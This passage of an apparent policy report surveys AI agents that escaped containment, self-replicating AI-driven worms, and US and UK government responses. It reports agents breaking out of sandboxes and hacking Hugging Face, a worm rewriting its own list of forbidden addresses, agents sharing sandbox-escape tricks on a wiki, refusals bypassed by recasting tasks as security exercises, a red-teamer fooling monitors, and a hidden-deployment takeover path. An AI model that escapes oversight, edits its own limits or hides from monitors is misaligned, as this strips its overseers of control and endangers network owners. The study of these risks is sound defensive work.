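| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time, but the researchers could often get past refusals by describing the task as a security exercise.

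Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps with a single attempt at each, although a real agent could try again.

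Palisade's online simulator produces a more alarming figure of 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. At that rate, the number doubles about every 53 minutes, and after another 12 hours there would be about 170 million copies, each on its own powerful machine. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade presents its figure as an upper limit.

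Air and colleagues' targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models.

Another experiment removed some of these advantages. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used a small open-weight model to direct it. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common vulnerabilities.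 After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62%.

The worm also read published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, and it needed no zero-days. Only 44% of its attempts worked, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), but many copies were trying at once. At one point, the worm found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it unprompted. The surrounding virtual network still contained the worm, which is a good argument for putting limits where an agent can't edit them.

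Ordinary household devices would give a worm many more targets, but they are still too weak to run a capable model. In October 2026, Anthropic ran a model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes at a combined 0.39 tokens a second, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token reply. In another Anthropic test, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 copied a much smaller model onto eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it takes up more than a terabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that no model was both small enough to fit on the devices and able to manage the copying.

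Hardware requirements are also the strongest objection to the claim that a frontier model could escape onto the internet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug such a model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild. He said the models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist essentially only in data centres.

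Tait is right about home computers and most office servers, but "zero chance" is too strong. An agent could rent or break into data-centre machines, and some of the July agents took over a customer's application at a cloud company. An escaped agent could also install a weaker model whose weights are public. In Palisade's tests, some agents downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face without any suggestion from the researchers. The weaker model would then be the one that spread, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

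The requirements therefore depend on what the agent is trying to keep running:

| | A frontier model outside its developer | A small open-weight model | Agents hidden inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Must copy closely guarded files | Can download them | Already in place |
| Computing power | Many specialised machines | One data-centre GPU per copy | The developer's own machines |
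| Money | Large rental bills, unless it steals the computing power | About $1–2 an hour per copy, or nothing on stolen machines | None |
| Main obstacle | Moving the weights and finding hardware | Finding weakly defended machines with GPUs | Staff and monitoring systems |

Running 1,000 copies of a small model on rented machines, at $1–2 an hour each, would cost roughly $0.7–1.4 million a month. An agent would need a steady income to pay for this, and accounts that pass identity checks. It could use stolen machines for free, but their owners may notice.

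The last column describes what METR calls a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded from its study in February and March 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

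This is the easiest way for an agent to keep running, because it doesn't have to steal weights or pay bills. It is also the closest to what has happened. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems while the models running them stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents stopped when OpenAI ended the runs.

The leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the relevant capability thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases. The timing is awkward because the Claude success rate in Palisade's test had risen from 6% to 81% in under a year. But the changes are easier to defend if hacking skill, which both companies still test, is the harder part of replication.

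So the premise already holds for small models against weak targets, but nobody has shown that it holds for a frontier model outside a data centre, or for any model that defenders are trying to remove.

### Defenders cannot find and stop them in time

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the agents' attack before their developer, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they broke in. OpenAI traced the activity to its own test 11 days after the agents returned to the internet. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

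OpenAI could have read its agents' reasoning as they worked, while Hugging Face had only its own logs. But OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the test, so the delay is stronger evidence of a gap in its monitoring than of any skill the agents had at hiding.

Other incidents took longer to surface. One of Anthropic's happened in January and came to light in August. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and shared ways around sandbox restrictions. Researchers revealed this only in September, and then found at least ten more websites that agents had used in the same way. Reuters also reported that month that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages,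 in May.

Once people noticed, OpenAI and AISI both began stopping their agents within hours. They could do this because the agents depended on computers that their operators controlled.

Self-sustaining copies would remove that advantage, because defenders would have to find each copy separately. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison slightly understates defenders' chances, because software that copies more than 100 gigabytes and then runs a GPU at full power is easier to spot than a stealthy intruder. Air and colleagues acknowledge these signals but point out that companies working with AI also produce them every day.

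MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes the case for defenders. MalwareTech stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading worm, in 2017 and helped take down several botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines under common control. He argues that attacks moved at machine speed long before AI agents did, and that the defences that stop the fastest attacks are neither new nor based on AI.

The history is accurate but only partly reassuring. WannaCry caused disruption around the world even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so defenders can stop it by patching those flaws, but Guan and colleagues' worm looked for a different way into each machine. Dividing a network into isolated parts would still slow such a worm, because this defense doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the worm will try.

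AI attackers have a weakness that WannaCry did not, because they depend on an AI model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Sabin (2026) reports his reasoning in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. A company can monitor the use of a commercial model and cut it off, while users of open-weight models still have to pay for computing power. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided part of this constraint by stealing its computing power. But its copies on weaker devices depended on the captured machines with GPUs, so defenders who found those machines could have cut off many copies at once.

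The hardest case for defenders would be an agent that can also deceive the people looking for it. METR tested this by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and plans, as they can read a model's chain of thought, would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thinks this would be very hard for current models. It also found agents noticeably weaker at stealth than at engineering.

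On this evidence, defenders can stop today's agents once they start looking for them, but they often start late. The premise would become much more plausible if agents learned to hide their reasoning or if self-sustaining copies spread widely before anyone raised an alarm.

### The damage would be catastrophic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay with the most specific forecast so far. He worried that in 6–12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow further if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

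Amodei used the forecast to argue that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him about the pace of development but did not endorse the botnet forecast in the reply that news outlets quoted.

Amodei states two of his assumptions when he imagines a swarm with greater capabilities than the July agents but "a similar level of misalignment", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Greater capabilities are plausible given how fast cyber skills have improved. Similar misalignment is less certain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their training and monitoring since July. But the problem has not gone away, as Mythos 5.1 often acted harmfully in Anthropic's simulated hacking tests.

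The forecast also depends on assumptions that the quoted passages do not explain. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the forecast "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei does not say how the swarm would break into so many systems, or how the botnet would survive and escape law enforcement. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it comprises so many networks and technologies. She thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

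Running a model on every captured device would also take a great deal of computing power, but a swarm might not need to do so. Agents could break into each device and then leave a small ordinary program on it, as traditional botnets do. The swarm would then need far fewer machines with GPUs, though nobody has shown that agents could keep such a network running against defenders.

In Amodei's forecast, the claim about damage doesn't depend on the claim about taking over the internet. NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, caused over $10 billion in damage without controlling more than a small part of the internet. A loss of $200 billion would be about 20 times as large. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause many billions in damage today by compromising just a few widely used software providers.

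In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a suspicion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. The outages support the claim that small failures can disrupt large services, because so much depends on a few systems. They also show how readily people now suspect AI without evidence.

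A loss of tens of billions of dollars is therefore quite plausible and has a precedent. A loss of hundreds of billions would require a much larger or longer attack than any so far. Control of the entire internet looks very unlikely within Amodei's time frame.

A society could recover from even the largest of these losses. Cotra is concerned with a worse outcome that doesn't involve a botnet. Speaking for herself, not METR, she said the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. In the path she describes, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then draw in newer, more capable models as the company develops them. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents control how it builds future systems. By then, governments and armies may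 depend on those systems too.

Her short-term prediction covers only the beginning of that path, not a takeover. In late August, she expected that agents would be able to set up a persistent hidden deployment within about six months.

Cotra's path avoids most of the specialists' objections to the botnet because the agents would not have to steal weights, pay for computing power or break into millions of different devices. Its weakness is that staff would have to miss the deployment for a long time while giving AI more and more authority. METR's spring findings suggest that a determined search would have exposed a large deployment at that time, but OpenAI's failure to follow up on its own alarms in May and June shows that companies don't always search. Cotra's percentage is an impression rather than a measurement, but she describes a specific sequence that companies can look for.

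### People who release such agents deliberately

A person could also build a self-spreading agent and release it on purpose. The first two premises would then no longer matter, because the agent would not need to escape a sandbox or disobey its instructions. Better sandboxes and better-behaved models would do little to prevent this.

Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate threat and think it faces fewer obstacles than a rogue agent does. Spies and criminals already use self-spreading software, and some would gain from a version that can find its own way into unfamiliar systems. Every open-weight model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is free to download, as is the software that turned it into an agent. Safety training is a weak barrier in these models because users can remove it.

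Some of this is already happening. The ARTEX attackers gave agents a goal and left them to work through many targets, though the agents did not copy themselves from victim to victim. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that in a number of cases attackers switched to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. According to a New York Times report that Sabin cites, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking. Using AI to help write a worm is a lesser step than having AI direct the worm as it spreads.

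Most attackers have reasons not to release a worm that spreads everywhere. A criminal who steals data for money wants to choose the victims and stay unnoticed, and such a worm attracts investigators. A spy has even more to lose from being noticed. These motives make a release less likely, but they didn't prevent WannaCry or NotPetya, and an attacker who wants disruption may not care where the worm spreads.

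An attacker might also intend a limited release and lose control of it. A worm that can edit its own code may remove the list of places it should leave alone, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. The misuse would then also be a loss of control, because the attacker would be no better able to stop the worm than its victims.

Guan and colleagues withheld important details of their worm, including the name of its model, and consulted their university and the Canadian government before publishing. They propose better ways to detect AI-driven worms, stricter isolation within networks, and a modified version of their own worm that finds vulnerabilities and patches them. The modified worm would also need careful containment, because it would be an agent built to break into computers and move between them.

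## How governments have responded to models' cyber capabilities

Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so the US government has more direct influence over their release than any other government. In 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to delay a launch. It also set up a secret process for examining new models. Britain has relied on testing and advice. Open-weight models are a few months behind the leading closed ones, so controlling American releases mostly gives defenders more time.

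### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

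Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

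The administration says it tried to persuade Anthropic before imposing export controls. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, said that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

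Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special. It tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence of a more serious one. Based on what is publicly known, withdrawing both models was out of proportion to the flaw. But officials had to decide quickly, and a minor bypass can be an early sign of a broader one.

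The legal basis was also unusual. Commerce regularly sends companies private letters telling them that they need a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that such letters usually concern chips or chip-making equipment and a specific customer in China. The Anthropic letter cited two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three problems:

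- Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software was not one.
- The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but the order covered every foreign person in the world.

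Congress was already considering a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A congressional letter of 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), questioned the new use of export law.

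Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it blocked harmless programming requests more often too.

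The order carried criminal penalties for disobedience, but it applied to only one company. It worked only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, and it could not have recalled an open-weight model. It also did not affect Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could do what had alarmed officials.

### Early access for the government

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had signed a milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

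BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or required approval before release.

The administration completed the detailed framework by early August and showed it to selected companies but not to the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. Companies don't have to publish the test results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration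 then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since publishing them could show attackers what the government considers possible or let developers train their models for the test. It is harder to defend secrecy about who must do what in a voluntary scheme, because companies that officials did not brief may decide not to take part if they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports this worry in the industry.

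OpenAI went through an improvised version of the process before the framework existed. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said this process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, the administration cleared a broad launch. OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive".

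The 30 days are useful if officials and infrastructure companies spend them finding and fixing flaws. But if open-weight models catch up with a closed model four to seven months after its release, the extra month gives defenders only 14–25% more time.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps add up to a de facto licensing system. He made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) and again in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Lawfare; Conner, 2026). Each step looks limited on its own. But Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market after a dispute with the company's chief executive, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to hold back its own model, then waited for permission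 to launch. Conner thinks companies that have seen what happened to Anthropic can't treat the government's requests as voluntary.

Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion. As early as June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the executive order as an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach.

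The administration can point to the order's explicit wording and the danger it was trying to address. Sobhan reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Some critics also accept that the government needs a way to intervene. Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

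"Licensing" accurately describes how the system worked for OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July, even though no law required a licence to launch a model. It gave companies less certainty than a formal licence would, because a licensing law would normally set the tests a model has to pass, a deadline for officials to decide and a way to appeal. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, yet Commerce ordered the model off the market three days after launch.

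De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that export rules for encryption have long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A rule for AI could similarly publish the capabilities that trigger a review without exposing secrets.

Conner's larger fear is that officials could show favouritism without anyone outside knowing. They could give one political party's organisation early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or delay one company and approve its rival. He does not claim that this has happened. The administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic over military uses of Claude makes the concern more credible. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* adds that the terms for lifting the controls were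 negotiated privately. Those terms therefore gave the next company little guidance.

### What government testers can and cannot demand

Britain's AISI measures what models can do without their filters and also tries to break those filters. Both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, need developers' consent to test models before release. Neither can force a company to postpone a launch.

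CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In May 2026, it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, but the White House told CAISI to take the announcement down. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

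Moving the work towards security agencies has an advantage, because the NSA knows which flaws matter to spies and can compare models with classified tools. But the public loses an independent check on developers' claims and now has to rely more on the companies' own reports and on AISI.

AISI's early access to new models has also become less certain. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with allies. AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a group of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models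 and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The request shows that a voluntary arrangement is fragile when a second government can interfere with it. It may also harm American security, because AISI has some of the best cyber ranges available and an attacker who gets a model will not attack only British networks.

Even with full access to a model, testers can show that its safeguards are hard to defeat, but not that no bypass exists. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards. They found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within days.

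What governments lacked in June was an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed four questions, which it is developing into a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- How much ability does the bypass add beyond what existing tools offer?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
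- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. A government would want to answer that question itself, because the developer has a commercial reason to choose a low score. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

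Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for joint testing, and to warn the government promptly about significant bypasses of those safeguards. These promises are voluntary, but they have more force than most voluntary promises because the Commerce Department can reimpose the export controls if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments.

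Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can do so without the developer's permission, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the tests are less useful because they happen after the model is published, when testers can only use the results to warn defenders.

### Help and instructions for defenders

The June executive order also contains a good deal about defence. It gave most of the agencies involved 30 days to act.

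| Measure | Whom it reaches | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security directives from CISA, the US cyber security agency | Civilian federal agencies | Yes |
| Priority for protecting military and national security systems | The agencies that run them | Yes, as an instruction from the president |
| A clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate their repair | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | No |
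| Easier access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, covered models | State and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | No, it is an offer of help |
| Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Anyone US prosecutors can reach | Yes, under existing criminal law |

Several companies may search the same software and report the same flaws, leaving a small team of maintainers to sort through all the reports. Better models are making this problem worse. By sharing the work of confirming and ranking reports, the clearinghouse should give maintainers more time for repairs. Anthropic has promised to take part, but the clearinghouse is voluntary and can't make a slow company fix its product.

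Offering tools to rural hospitals and local utilities is also sensible, but they need staff to use them. A model that finds 50 flaws in a hospital's network is of little use if one technician looks after all its computers. The order provides no new money for these hospitals and utilities. It only asks officials to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for developers of AI tools that detect flaws.

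Outside federal agencies, most official action has been advice. British ministers published an open letter in April 2026, and the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made a joint call. In November, the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX. None of these could compel a private company to act. Companies with capable security teams may respond quickly, but organisations that have forgotten about a server they left online years ago are the least likely to read an alert about it.

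The FBI's warning was still useful because it was specific. A company that knows it may have less than three hours to react can, for example, have someone on call at night to disconnect a machine.

Defensive measures also have a growing advantage over release controls. A repaired flaw or a working alarm protects against an attacker using Claude, DeepSeek or no model at all, so it remains useful when open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

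### Chinese open models and the chips behind them

The White House framework excludes all open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the exclusion covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

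Extending the framework could reach American developers but would probably have little effect on Chinese ones, who have no reason to seek the White House's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese open models. Two other experts told Axios that exempting open models might even help Chinese companies, because they make many of the best ones.

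The US government has considered more direct measures. In 2025, the administration looked at letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access unless a licence was granted. Either step could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models, but criminals who had already downloaded one could still use it.

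A 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record. The chairs recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives. The recommendations are not binding, and they are aimed at the risk that an American company might build its systems on a model it can't trust, rather than at attackers who choose a Chinese model because its safeguards are weak.

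Governments can influence models before they are published by controlling access to computing power. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, so export controls have to act at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Chinese laboratories had been getting round earlier limits by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them.

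A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule binds exporters and data-centre operators, and it has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because the Commerce Department has long controlled chip exports.

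The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. All else being equal, the slower schedule would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, which would give defenders much more time than the 30 days in the executive order.

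The real gain could be smaller. The rule requires licences rather than banning all access, and Chinese companies may use domestic chips or learn to train models more efficiently. The rule also doesn't affect models that are already public. But it is the only one of these measures that could slow the development of the open models, while the others give American developers or defenders a short head start over them.

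### The warnings about cryptography

In early December 2026, officials turned to the risk from AI models that had begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. Better patching of ordinary software would not remove this risk. Two sets of discoveries, which are easy to confuse, became public within days of each other.

On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not say which systems were affected. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that, after consulting technology companies, the agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged government and industry to upgrade faster. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's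 current term for AI.

The agencies linked their warning to new models' ability to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, which suggests that models played an important part in these discoveries. It isn't clear from public accounts of the warning which model made which discovery or how much researchers contributed.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer checked the proofs. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. British officials said these papers were separate from the undisclosed discoveries, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*.

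Governments recommend lattice cryptography, and the US standards agency NIST has approved two lattice-based methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. A panel of cryptographers found that Claude's attack breaks neither of them. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue switching to these methods. Britain's NCSC also said the research did not threaten the two standards, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

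Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the switch in a joint statement but set no deadlines for individual products. Their support could matter more than a government appeal because these companies can upgrade the browsers, phones and cloud services that billions of people use. Smaller organisations still have to find the old cryptography in their own software. The NCSC advises them to identify vulnerable systems and plan upgrades, starting with valuable data and critical infrastructure.

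The December statement is advice and imposes no timetable on private companies. The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to upgrade their encryption faster, and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. An upgrade can't protect messages already collected, but it would protect later ones equally well against closed and open-weight models, as long as nobody breaks the mathematics behind the new encryption.

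## How governments have responded to loss of containment

US measures on models' cyber capabilities mostly apply to models that a company sells or is about to sell. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI kept for its own use, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. Since July 2026, governments have had to consider what duties a company has to the public when it uses such a model only internally, and whom it must tell when agents escape containment.

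### First reactions in Washington and London

The White House said little about the incident, but it was monitoring it as of 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Sam Altman visited the following week, and the administration then invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a meeting on 4 August about the voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking skills, according to The Business Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*. These tests can show that a model can break out of a sandbox, but not whether the company's own sandboxes would contain it.

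Five Democratic senators asked Trump that day to work with Congress on a law making the tests permanent. In a letter quoted in ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026), they warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look more attractive.

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats asked Altman how OpenAI monitored agents during tests, and 22 sent similar questions to Dario Amodei, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Another letter, from 19 members, asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with both men. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that his spokesman did not respond to requests for comment. As the minority party in the House, Democrats could request testimony and logs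 but not compel them.

In its reply to the lawmakers on 2 September, OpenAI said it was building "automated shutdown capabilities" and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes the eventual aim as fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems; until then, people decide whether to stop a run.

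An automatic switch might have stopped the run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue on 27 June. But such a switch needs working monitors and must be out of reach of agents with administrator rights.

OpenAI did not send the logs of the attack. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the request, called this "deeply concerning", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

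In October, 20 House Democrats wrote again, asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on model development until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, the dispute may make other staff warier of talking to outsiders, who have few other ways to learn about incidents inside a company.

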